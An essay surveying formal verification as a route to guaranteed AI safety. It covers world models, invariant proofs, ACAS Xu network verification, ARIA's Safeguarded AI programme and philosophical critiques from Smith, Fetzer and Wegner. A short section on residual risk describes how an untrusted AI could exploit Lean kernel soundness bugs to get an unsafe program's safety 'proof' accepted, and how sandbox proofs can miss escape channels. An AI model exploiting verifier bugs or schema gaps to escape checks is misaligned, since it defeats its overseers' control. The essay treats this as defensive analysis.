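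In their formal definition, a policy π takes the history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is hurt. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range.

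The world model gives a set of distributions because designers often cannot justify a single one. Suppose that a plant's cooling pump fails on any given day with a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000, and that a failure violates the specification. The verifier has to assume the worst, and its bound on the probability of a violation within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)³⁶⁵ ≈ 7 per cent.

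A regulator can then dispute the figure of 1 in 5,000 or refuse to accept a risk of 7 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues see this openness to outside challenge as one of the main benefits of their approach.

They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have audited in full (3) | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
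| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for failures, using the system's internal states (5) | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

Designers can mix levels within a system, using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. They can also reduce what they need to prove. If the system's permission to operate expires after a month unless the verifier renews it, the proof has to cover only that month. Monitors can check for signs that the world model is wrong and switch control to a simpler backup system. The backup matters in a car, for example, because switching off the controller on a motorway would be unsafe.

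An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. This doesn't seem to follow, because a saboteur needs to understand only one way of bringing down a power grid, whereas a guarantee requires a model that covers all of them. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Jobst Heitzig, answering Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), still questioned what a "guarantee" guarantees when every model is wrong to some extent.

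### A finite proof about an endless run

Many systems that people want to guarantee have no fixed stopping time, so a verifier cannot check their runs one by one. An invariant avoids this problem, as it did for the two-state Turing machine, and it also works when the system has infinitely many states and outsiders can interfere with it.

One example is a tank that holds 100 litres of water. Once a second, a controller reads a gauge and signals the inlet valve to open or close, but the valve responds a second late. The open valve lets in at most 2 litres a second. People draw off water whenever they like. The gauge can be wrong by up to 1 litre in either direction. The specification is that the water never exceeds 100 litres. The controller signals the valve to open if the gauge reads 95 litres or less, and to close otherwise.

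Write x for the true level at the moment of a reading, and let v be 1 if the valve will be open during the coming second and 0 if it will be closed. The statement x ≤ 100 is not an invariant, because a tank that holds 100 litres with the valve about to be open may hold 102 a second later. A slightly stronger statement does work:

x + 2v ≤ 100.

This is true at the start if the tank is empty and the valve closed. Suppose it is true at some reading, and let x′ and v′ be the values a second later. At most 2v litres come in during that second, so x′ ≤ x + 2v ≤ 100. If the controller has just ordered the valve closed, v′ is 0, so x′ + 2v′ ≤ 100. If it has ordered the valve open, the gauge read 95 or less, so x was at most 96 and x′ is at most 98, which again gives x′ + 2v′ ≤ 100. The invariant therefore holds at every reading, however long the controller runs. Between readings the level never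 exceeds x + 2v, so the tank never overflows.

The proof covers every pattern of water use over any length of time. Building a system for verification can involve changing the design so that a proof is possible. With a threshold of 96, the proof would fail, and the designer could see from the failed case how the tank might overflow. The gauge reads 96 when the tank holds 97, the controller keeps the valve open, and the level rises to 99 and then to 101 before an order to close can take effect. Lowering the threshold to 95 gives up a little capacity but allows the proof to succeed.

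A trained network could replace the controller's rule, as long as it never orders the valve open when the gauge reads more than 95. The proof would still hold even if the network closed the valve earlier than necessary, for reasons nobody understands.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and prototype neural networks for it became a standard test case for verification. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which developers worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing it with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system issues the one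 with the lowest score. The system switches between networks according to its previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked these networks in isolation. Each network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). If one knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, could determine whether any input violates a given property. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method by temporarily allowing a unit's output to be wrong for its input. It corrects these errors one by one, and considers the on and off cases separately only for units it has had to correct several times. In practice, it never had to consider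 the two cases separately for most units.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, and six held on every network they checked. For example, they proved for 42 networks that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. A seventh property, about distant and much slower intruders, held on 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing, but the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on an eighth property. The remaining two failed on at least some networks. One failure was acceptable behaviour, while the other revealed an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table. They did not claim strict soundness, because the program used rounded arithmetic, and they left it to future work to show that an aircraft following the advisories avoids collisions.

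Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, addressed that question by combining the networks with a model of how the aircraft move. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory exactly and at once. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation and, for simplicity, checked for collisions once a second.

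They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so the verifier had only finitely many inputs to check. The verifier works backwards from collisions. For each small region of colliding states, it computes all the states that could have led there one second earlier, keeps those in which the networks would have given the required advisory, and repeats the process. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a route to a collision. If every backward path ends before reaching such a state, the rounded system is safe.

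With about 1.27 million starting regions, the verifier usually found a collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these cases on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the drone is already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the system turns it back into its path. In another, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are very different inputs to the network.

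Random testing did much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters for each of two situations. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and were losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

None of this contradicts the proofs in *Reluplex*, which are about single outputs. A collision depends on a long series of outputs and on how quickly the aircraft turns, which is a good reason to include a world model in the guarantee. The result is about early prototypes, so it is not evidence that any aircraft now in service is unsafe.

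Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system never collides when the drone flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It does not cover the original networks, because they receive exact positions. But engineers could build the rounding into the aircraft, and the proof would then cover the system that flies, although it would still rely on the assumptions about sensors and intruders. The controller would probably perform slightly worse, much as the tank loses some capacity.

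### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Reachability analysis is now the usual way to check a learned controller together with the system it controls. It generally runs forwards in time from a set of possible starting states, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) is a recent example. The verifier computes a set that contains every output the network could give for those states, then a set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision, and repeats both steps from there. The result is a tube around all the possible trajectories. If the tube avoids the unsafe states, the controller is safe for the period the tube covers.

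Each set is usually somewhat larger than it needs to be, and the excess accumulates. If every step made the set 1 per cent too wide, after 1,000 steps it would be about 20,000 times too wide and would be useless to an engineer. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, gives this as the reason such tools cannot provide guarantees without a time limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a faster method of this kind, includes a fixed number of steps in its definition of the system.

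For a guarantee with no time limit, researchers return to invariants, often in the form of a barrier certificate. This is a function of the state that is at most 0 at the start and above 0 in every unsafe state, and that no step can raise from 0 or below to above 0. In the tank example, x + 2v − 100 is such a function. *Vancomycert* also describes a method called VerSAILLE, which resembles replacing the tank's rule with a network. Engineers use a proof assistant to prove that any controller that stays within certain limits is safe for ever. They then turn these limits into a condition on the network's individual outputs, which a network verifier checks. Any network that passes has the guarantee with no time limit, as VerSAILLE's developers have demonstrated on collision-avoidance benchmarks. Checks on a network alone, like those of Katz and colleagues, can therefore establish safety if someone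 has first proved that passing them is enough.

Much recent work brings the verifier into training. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, notes that penalising instability at sampled states during training doesn't guarantee stability at other states. One remedy, covered in the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), is to train a controller and a certificate together. The verifier searches for a state where the certificate fails, the training program adjusts both networks to handle that state, and this repeats until the verifier can show that no such state exists. Davydov's paper and *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) both use certificates which show that any two trajectories of the system move closer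 together. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) instead takes a finished controller that has failed verification and modifies it until it passes. This is difficult because the decision that needs to change may come several steps before the violation.

These methods partly address the worry that training may produce a network with no manageable safety proof, since developers can train for the proof and discard any network that fails. So far they work for controllers of physical systems, whose state is typically a short list of numbers. Harapanahalli and Coogan note that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks, and the networks in language models are vastly larger. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) says that safety under time delays and uncertain parameters is still a bottleneck. The tank's delay caused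 little trouble only because its length was known exactly.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to put the wider scheme into practice with a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally led. The first version of the programme's thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business- and safety-critical domains, as Ammann recalls in the second version, *Safeguarded AI*. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Technical Area 1 was to build a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 was to do the machine learning, and DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists an £18 million call for a single team to lead its second phase.

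That phase did not go ahead. ARIA (2025) said in November that the programme would more likely than not have selected no team. Based on the trend over the last four or five frontier models, its leaders now expected many of the capabilities they needed to arrive soon by default, which made a dedicated team seem much less valuable. They moved their effort to the tools in Technical Area 1. Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director, and ARIA named cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The official goal is still broader. ARIA wants quantitative guarantees for AI-produced code, control systems and models, and mentions energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design as possible places to demonstrate them.

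In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought that AI might soon prove properties of programs "vastly faster and better" than was then possible. The most direct test of this forecast is a set of eight projects, on which ARIA is spending £22 million, to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still treats the forecast as an open question for software of this size. People have managed such proofs by hand, most famously for the seL4 operating-system kernel, but only with enormous effort. AI's recent success with mathematical theorems is encouraging, but a lot of commercial software has no complete specification, so it is less clear than with a theorem what must be proved.

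Starting with cybersecurity follows Tegmark and Omohundro's advice to begin where specifications are easy to write. It also postpones the hardest parts of the scheme, such as a world model that includes people and a formal definition of harm. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a proof that agents could not leave their sandbox would have been valuable if it rested on an adequate model of the sandbox. Such a proof would not have covered harm that agents can do with the access their users deliberately give them.

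## The view that a proof covers the model and not the machine

The proof that the tank never overflows assumes that the tank's gauge is never wrong by more than 1 litre. If the gauge sticks, the proof is still valid, but the tank may overflow. Some philosophers and engineers argue that every proof about a computer system has this weakness, since no proof can establish its own adequacy claim, and that "guarantee" is therefore the wrong word. The argument is older than AI safety, and its best-known versions date from the 1980s, when the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification.

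### A false alarm in Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon.

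In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the alarm. The program handled its signals as the designers intended, but their model of the sky left out the moon. Smith holds that a model always stands between a program and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and other descriptions relate to models, he says, but nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. A correctness proof doesn't cover that second relation. It shows only that the program agrees with a specification written in the same terms, which Smith would prefer to call "relative consistency".

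The specification can also fail to express what its writer wanted. Suppose a factoring program must take a number C and output A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always outputs 1 and C provably meets this specification. If the programmer then forbids 1 as an answer, the program can still return −1 and −14 for 14. Physical objects are harder to specify. A contract for a refrigerator might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, but it probably won't rule out a refrigerator that throws things across the kitchen when the door opens. The contract may also be too strict, since a good refrigerator will violate it if the owner runs a toaster inside.

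Smith still thinks that proofs are useful, because trying to construct one makes programmers spell out their model, and they often find bugs on the way. This benefit may matter more than he allows. Anyone trying to prove that an alarm at Thule meant an attack would have needed the premise that only missiles return the radar echoes that trigger it. The designers might not have thought of the moon even after writing this down, but an astronomer could have read the premise and seen that it was false.

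Smith rejects the idea that a proof could replace experience of a system in use. He worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that would need an estimated 10 million lines of code and that nobody could test in a real war. Simulated attacks would not solve the problem, because the people who write a simulation build it from the same model. For example, a simulator that left out the moon would not have revealed the flaw in the Thule system.

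### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer drew a stronger conclusion. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, claims that verification as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Fetzer's argument goes roughly like this:

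1. The aim of program verification is to guarantee, by deduction, how a program will perform when a computer runs it.
2. Deduction can give conclusive results about abstract objects, such as algorithms. Its results about a physical object are only as certain as the premises about that object.
3. A program that a computer can run is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
4. People learn about such systems from experience, which never gives them certainty.
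5. So deduction can't guarantee how a program will perform.
6. So there is little to gain from seeking such guarantees, and much to lose if people trust them.

This argument expands a three-step summary by the verification researchers Bevier, M. K. Smith and Young, reported in Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Fetzer called their summary reasonable, so long as the first premise stated the verifiers' aim and not his own. The inference to 5 looks valid, and few of his critics denied that computers are physical or that experience is fallible. They mostly attacked premise 1 and the inference to 6.

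### The replies from verification researchers

Fetzer's article provoked an angry response. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers accused him of attacking a straw man. They denied that the field aimed to give an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and complained that he cited no one who had claimed it did. Fetzer replied that Hoare and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had held this view, if not in those words.

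McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft by one of the founders of AI research, rejects Fetzer's conclusions but gives him some support by describing the goal of verification as eliminating the need to test programs on cases. McCarthy then lists things that can still go wrong with a verified program. The machine may break, its manual may be wrong, the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) or the verifier may have bugs, and the specification may not capture what the customer wanted. Premise 1 therefore seems to describe a real ambition, though one that most people working on verification would have qualified if pressed.

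Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the claim that nobody can verify a physical program against any specification. A logically true specification holds whatever happens, so every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. But such a specification rules nothing out, so Fetzer's argument still applies to any specification that excludes something the hardware might do.

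A better reply is that all applied mathematics has the same limitation. Barwise argues that we can learn about a machine from a theorem about a model if the important features of the two correspond, at least in normal circumstances. Usually no one can prove this correspondence, but there can be good evidence for it. Computers are a favourable case, because people built them and understand how they work. Bevier, Smith and Young argue that if verifiers model a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining difference between a physical gate and a Boolean function is too small to matter. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) compares program proofs to Newton's mechanics, which is wrong about electrons and black holes but accurate enough to land people on the moon.

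Fetzer accepted more of this than the tone of the debate suggests. He protested that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. In a newsgroup post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he wrote that proofs give only relative and inconclusive evidence about performance, but should be one method among several for assessing software. Charlie Martin, a defender of verification who had been arguing with him, found almost nothing in it to disagree with. So the applied-mathematics reply does not refute 5, if "guarantee" means certainty, but it refutes 6, because an inconclusive proof can still be worth having if nobody mistakes it for a conclusive one.

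Another reader, Ralph Johnson, objected that testing can't provide an absolute guarantee either, and Fetzer's own premise 4 supports him. Paulson notes that an experienced driver can try a car briefly and predict how it will behave on a steep hill, whereas software can be like a car that drives beautifully but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A proof can cover every such case in the model, but only a test involves the actual machine.

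In practice engineers use both proof and testing. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, what was left to test in a kernel with a full correctness proof. Klein's answer included code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the kernel's interface does what its designers meant. Paulson also mentions researchers who found bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler, but only in its unverified parts. Two systems are not much evidence, but they suggest that proofs prevent errors in the code they cover and that the remaining errors are elsewhere.

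Johnson's defence of verification also included an example that shows its limits. He had heard that a radiation machine, the Therac-25, killed patients because it emitted too much power. He wrote that he would have prevented this by putting a check in the one subroutine that turned on the power, which would guarantee that the program never set a fatal dose. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, replied that it had in fact released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. Johnson's check would not have prevented the deaths, although it would have been easy to prove correct.

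### Programs that act on the world

Barwise thinks the real difficulty lies in proving that a whole computer system does its job, not just that its program computes the right function. Such a proof needs a model of the world that includes the users' beliefs about the program, their goals and their skill with a mouse. He writes that modelling a computer or the solar system is easy by comparison.

McCarthy draws a similar distinction with two terms from the philosophy of language. An illocutionary specification concerns a program's inputs and outputs, and a perlocutionary one concerns their effects. For a program that directs landings at an airport, an illocutionary specification might be that it never clears a plane to land until the previous one has left the runway, while the perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely. Whether the program meets the first is a purely mathematical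 question, but whether it meets the second depends on sensors, radios, obedient pilots and the absence of planes that aren't using the system. McCarthy thinks mathematics can help with the second too, given a good enough theory of pilots and planes.

That condition limits the applied-mathematics reply. The reply is strong for circuits and aircraft dynamics, where the mathematics is good and engineers have checked it many times. It is much weaker for an AI system that gives people advice or carries out tasks on the internet. Most of what the public wants from such a system concerns the effects its words have on people, and nobody has a comparable theory of what people do with advice.

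### Dickson's limitations and Omohundro's answers

In 2024 Andrew Dickson used the argument against the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues. He listed five limitations that he expected to hold in the near term, and Omohundro replied.

Dickson's most general claim is that nobody will get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, they will get proofs about rough approximations over short periods. He points out that self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash. NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool checked for bugs in the code, not whether the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

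Omohundro answers that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena. He cites Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. He adds that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and that experiments and theory connect these models to the fundamental laws.

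If he is right about the physics, this answers the complaint that there is no complete set of rules to reason from, but it doesn't show that anyone can do the reasoning. Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a water valve from the Standard Model. Engineers use simpler models with approximations chosen for the job, and often justify them by measurement rather than derivation. These models are excellent for many devices, especially with a generous safety margin. But the claim that a particular valve fits its model is still empirical, as Smith and Fetzer said.

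Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He thinks that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders of the proposals reply that they had narrower specifications in mind, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. This reply is fair, because checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a body, though it won't stop a pathogen that isn't on the list.

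Omohundro's reply is to start with infrastructure that AI might attack, which engineers can design to be verifiable. The proof then only has to show that a specified class of attackers can't, for example, extract a cryptographic key. This is far more plausible than proving that an AI system is harmless. A programmer might prove that a web service has no exploitable bugs of its own, but proving that it will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database would require a model of every database it could reach.

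Even with a perfect model, a verifier needs to know the system's starting state, which can take a lot of data to describe. Dickson notes that a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Design for verification also helps here, because engineers can set a device's starting state instead of measuring it, though they can't do this for the people who use the device.

Dickson doubts AI will remove these obstacles before it is too late, and expects that only a superintelligence could. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The mathematics OpenAI released in October suggests those experts were roughly right. But Dickson doubted AI's help with models and specifications, and had already granted that it would help with proofs.

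Finally, Dickson argues that proofs about physical systems will not be easy for outsiders to check. A buyer who verifies every line of a proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to find out whether the synthesiser on the bench matches the one in the proof, with no altered chips or hidden back doors. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. He concludes that guarantees would require intensive and continual inspections. Omohundro's proposals include hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it, and sensors that provably transmit only when they detect a specified situation. Such devices could reduce the need for repeated inspections, but somebody would still have to check that the factory built them as designed.

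### Has the problem only moved?

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, makes a similar complaint about the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. He likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio. But he thinks that asking for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier leaves the problem unsolved, having "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still convince him that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

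Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof moves the problem to the model, but this sometimes makes the problem easier. Before the proof, an engineer had to worry about every possible pattern of water use in the tank. Afterwards, the engineer has only a few claims to check, chiefly the gauge's error, the valve's delay and the greatest rate of flow, and a technician can measure all three in an afternoon. For a system that gives medical or political advice, the problem moves to a model of human society, which is no easier to check than the system itself. Threat modelling would be at least as useful there. Threat modelling and world modelling are also more alike than Hatfield-Dodds suggests, since a world model is partly a list of things that could happen, written so that a computer can work out the consequences.

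### Four places where risk remains

Kang and Kim give the most precise account of what a proof leaves open. They say the risk moves to four places: the verifier, the theory it works in, the definitions, and what they call the schema, which links the model to the deployed system.

The verifier is itself a program, and it may accept something that isn't a proof. This happened in 2026 with Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking formal proofs. Every proof in Lean has to pass a core program, the kernel. Version 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that an OpenAI model had helped to find. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness problems, which AI-driven adversarial testing had found. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving the statement "False". Since every statement follows from a false one, anybody who knew the trick could in principle have got Lean to accept a proof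 that any program was safe.

This is a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which people can let an untrusted AI search for proofs because the checker will reject bad ones. McCarthy suggested using a verifier to check proofs about itself, arguing that its bugs were unlikely to be the kind that would make it wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, but an AI trying to get a bad program approved would look for bugs of that kind. Kang and Kim list remedies that would probably reduce the risk a great deal, such as rechecking proofs with an independent verifier and keeping the kernel small enough for people to examine. It is also encouraging that developers learned of the Lean bugs from testers.

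The theory matters because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including falsehoods. Kang and Kim show that if the theory is consistent, any safety statement it proves is true. Suppose a theory T proves that program P is safe, but P commits a violation on input x after s steps. That violation is a finite computation, and T is strong enough to prove the result of any finite computation. So T also proves that P is unsafe, and is therefore inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But every proof in T relies on the same assumption, and logicians have examined the standard theories for about a century, so of the four places, this is surely the one that should worry engineers least.

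The definitions include the specification. A proof that a sandbox never violates a formula rules out escapes only to the extent that the formula correctly defines an escape. This is Smith's factoring problem again. Only people who read the definitions can judge whether they are right.

The schema settles which channels of the real system count as inputs to the model and which real events count as violations. If it leaves out a channel, a proof can be valid and still not prevent an escape. Kang and Kim think a channel was left out for the sandbox in the Hugging Face attack, so a valid proof would not have prevented an escape there. Pure mathematics has no such gap because its theorems don't have to describe a deployed system. Kang and Kim say that proofs can share everything except the schema, which has to be tested again on each deployed system. This seems to slightly overstate how far definitions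 can be shared, since people will often have to write a new specification for a new kind of system. But they are right that an attacker would look for gaps in the schema. The schema has to support what Smith called the relation between model and world, and forty years later people still have to check that relation by comparing the two.

### Physical bounds

One response is to rely on the software as little as possible. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach, whatever state its software is in. The analogy is a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high and takes no interest in why. For example, if the motors of a 20-kilogram robot can't drive it faster than half a metre per second on a level floor, its kinetic energy there never exceeds

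½ × 20 × 0.5² = 2.5 joules,

and no error in the robot's network can change that.

Young is motivated by the idea that a specification of something like harm will always be incomplete. He treats the truth about what is harmful as a random quantity O and the AI's specification as another quantity I. His theorem is that whenever there is any uncertainty about O, the information that I carries about O is strictly less than the total information in O. He derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, and the assumption that harm is external to the system. The inequality alone allows the two amounts to be equal, as they would be if the specification tracked the truth perfectly. The strict result therefore depends on the assumption, which is plausible for harm, but the theorem mostly restates it.

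The case for physical limits doesn't depend on the theorem. Physical limits still need an adequacy claim, but the claim is about a motor or a breaker, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a network with billions of weights. Young presents the work, which is still conceptual, as a complement to software methods. Physical limits suit robots better than language models, whose worst effects may come from what people do with their output. Somebody still has to choose the right quantity to limit. On the Therac-25, a breaker that capped the beam's power would not have tripped, because the power was correct, but a switch that cut the beam whenever the filter was out of place would have protected the patients.

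## The view that the model must include interaction and time

In a Turing machine, all the input is on the tape at the start, and steps have no duration. These two idealisations seem unsuited to a model of an AI agent. An agent that books train tickets, for example, receives most of its input after it has started work, and it can fail just by acting too late. Several computer scientists therefore want to keep using formal models, but ones in which messages arrive during the run and clocks advance.

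### Wegner's case against the Turing machine

The computer scientist Peter Wegner (1997) gave the boldest version of the argument. A Turing machine can't accept input while it computes, so he thought it couldn't model tasks that depend on what happens along the way, such as driving home from work. A bank account is another example. The answer to a request for the balance depends on deposits and withdrawals that the request doesn't mention, so it isn't a function of the request. Wegner called a Turing machine with added input and output actions an "interaction machine". He claimed that no ordinary Turing machine can reproduce its behaviour, because a tape holds a finite input and an outside adversary can always send one more message.

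His simplest interaction machine repeats every message it receives. He thought even this machine has richer behaviour than a Turing machine, because it can use the abilities of whatever it interacts with. For example, someone who knows nothing about chess can play two masters at once and break even by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. The masters do all the thinking, so this hardly shows that copying computes anything new, but it does illustrate a limit on proofs about code. One can prove that the copying program's output repeats its input, but whether it ever outputs a command to delete a hospital's records depends on the messages it receives. The same limit applies to proofs about an agent that pastes text from web pages into a command line.

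Wegner also accepted that one can often prove an interactive system is capable of correct behaviour, but he held that proofs that it never behaves incorrectly are "generally impossible". He argued that the possible input streams are infinite sequences, too many for any procedure to list, so no logic can capture everything the machine might do. If he were right, almost no agent could have a guarantee of safety.

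The argument fails because a proof doesn't have to list the cases it covers. The invariant for the water tank covers every pattern of water use, even though there are too many patterns to list. Wegner allowed for proofs under "carefully qualified conditions", and the tank's limits on flow and gauge error are such conditions. His practical advice has aged better. He recommended describing a large system by its interfaces (for an airline reservation system, what it offers to travel agents, passengers and accountants) and checking results while it runs.

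### Processes instead of functions

Milner's 1997 lecture *Turing, Computing and Communication* distinguishes more carefully between conventional programs and interactive systems. To its user, a conventional program means the mathematical function it evaluates. The users of an interactive system are inside it, and they care about the whole conversation, which may have no final result. Milner therefore took the meaning of an interactive agent to be a process rather than a function.

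Two programs that double numbers illustrate the difference. One replies to each number as it arrives. The other waits for an end marker and then prints all its answers. If the tape holds 3, 5 and an end marker, both programs write 6 and 10, so they compute the same function. But if a user needs to see the first answer before choosing the next number, the second program leaves the user waiting forever.

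In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) asks what the Internet computes and answers that it is surely not a mathematical function. He also points out a weakness in the interactive view, the lack of an agreed theory of processes. Definitions of computable functions all converged on the same class, but researchers have proposed hundreds of formal languages and notions of equivalence for processes. In *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, Abramsky (2017) concludes that there is "no plausible Church-Turing thesis for processes". Whether one process faithfully simulates another depends on which differences matter, and that varies by application. For example, the two doubling programs are equivalent for someone who sends a file of numbers overnight but not for someone at a keyboard.

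Guarantees transfer less easily between process models than between types of Turing machine. Turing machines can compute the same functions however many tapes they have, so a verifier asking only what a program computes can ignore the number of tapes. No similar general result holds for process models, so a proof about an agent in one model may not carry over to another that treats waiting or simultaneous messages differently.

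### Why both sides can be right

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, defend the Turing machine against a later paper by Wegner and Eberbach. They note that in Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence, a computer converses with a person by typed messages, and that Turing saw no need for a new kind of machine to do this.

One of their arguments uses a recording. Suppose someone records on paper tape every keystroke that a computer receives during its working life, then feeds the tape to an identical computer. The second computer goes through the same states and gives the same outputs, although all its input was on the tape from the start. This is correct, but the tape is complete only after the interaction is over. It also reproduces only one interaction, and a verifier needs to know about all the interactions that could have happened.

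Their other argument, which avoids this problem, starts with a Turing machine that reads a message from an input tape, works on a second tape, writes its reply on a third and halts. If we change its rules so that it returns to its starting state instead of halting, without erasing the work tape, it will read the next message, and its reply can depend on everything that came before. This is still a Turing machine, though one that never halts, and it can handle any message anyone sends. Each of its replies is a computable function of the messages so far, so interaction alone does not enable a computer to solve the halting problem.

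A machine's surroundings could in principle supply answers that no machine can compute. Turing allowed for this in 1939 with the oracle machine, a Turing machine that can consult an outside source. *Turing's Titanic Machine*, a review written for the centenary of his birth, uses the oracle machine to answer an example from Wegner and Dina Goldin, a recipe instruction to toss a mixture lightly until it is crumbly. No one can calculate in advance how long this will take, because it depends on things like humidity, but a machine that keeps checking the mixture can follow the recipe by ordinary rules.

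Prasse and Rittgen (1998) say in *Why Church's thesis still holds* that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. This difference explains most of the disagreement. Interaction adds no computable functions, as Cockshott and Michaelson argue, but Wegner is right that a list of computable functions does not describe a conversation. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students, says that all his arguments are faulty but contain a good idea.

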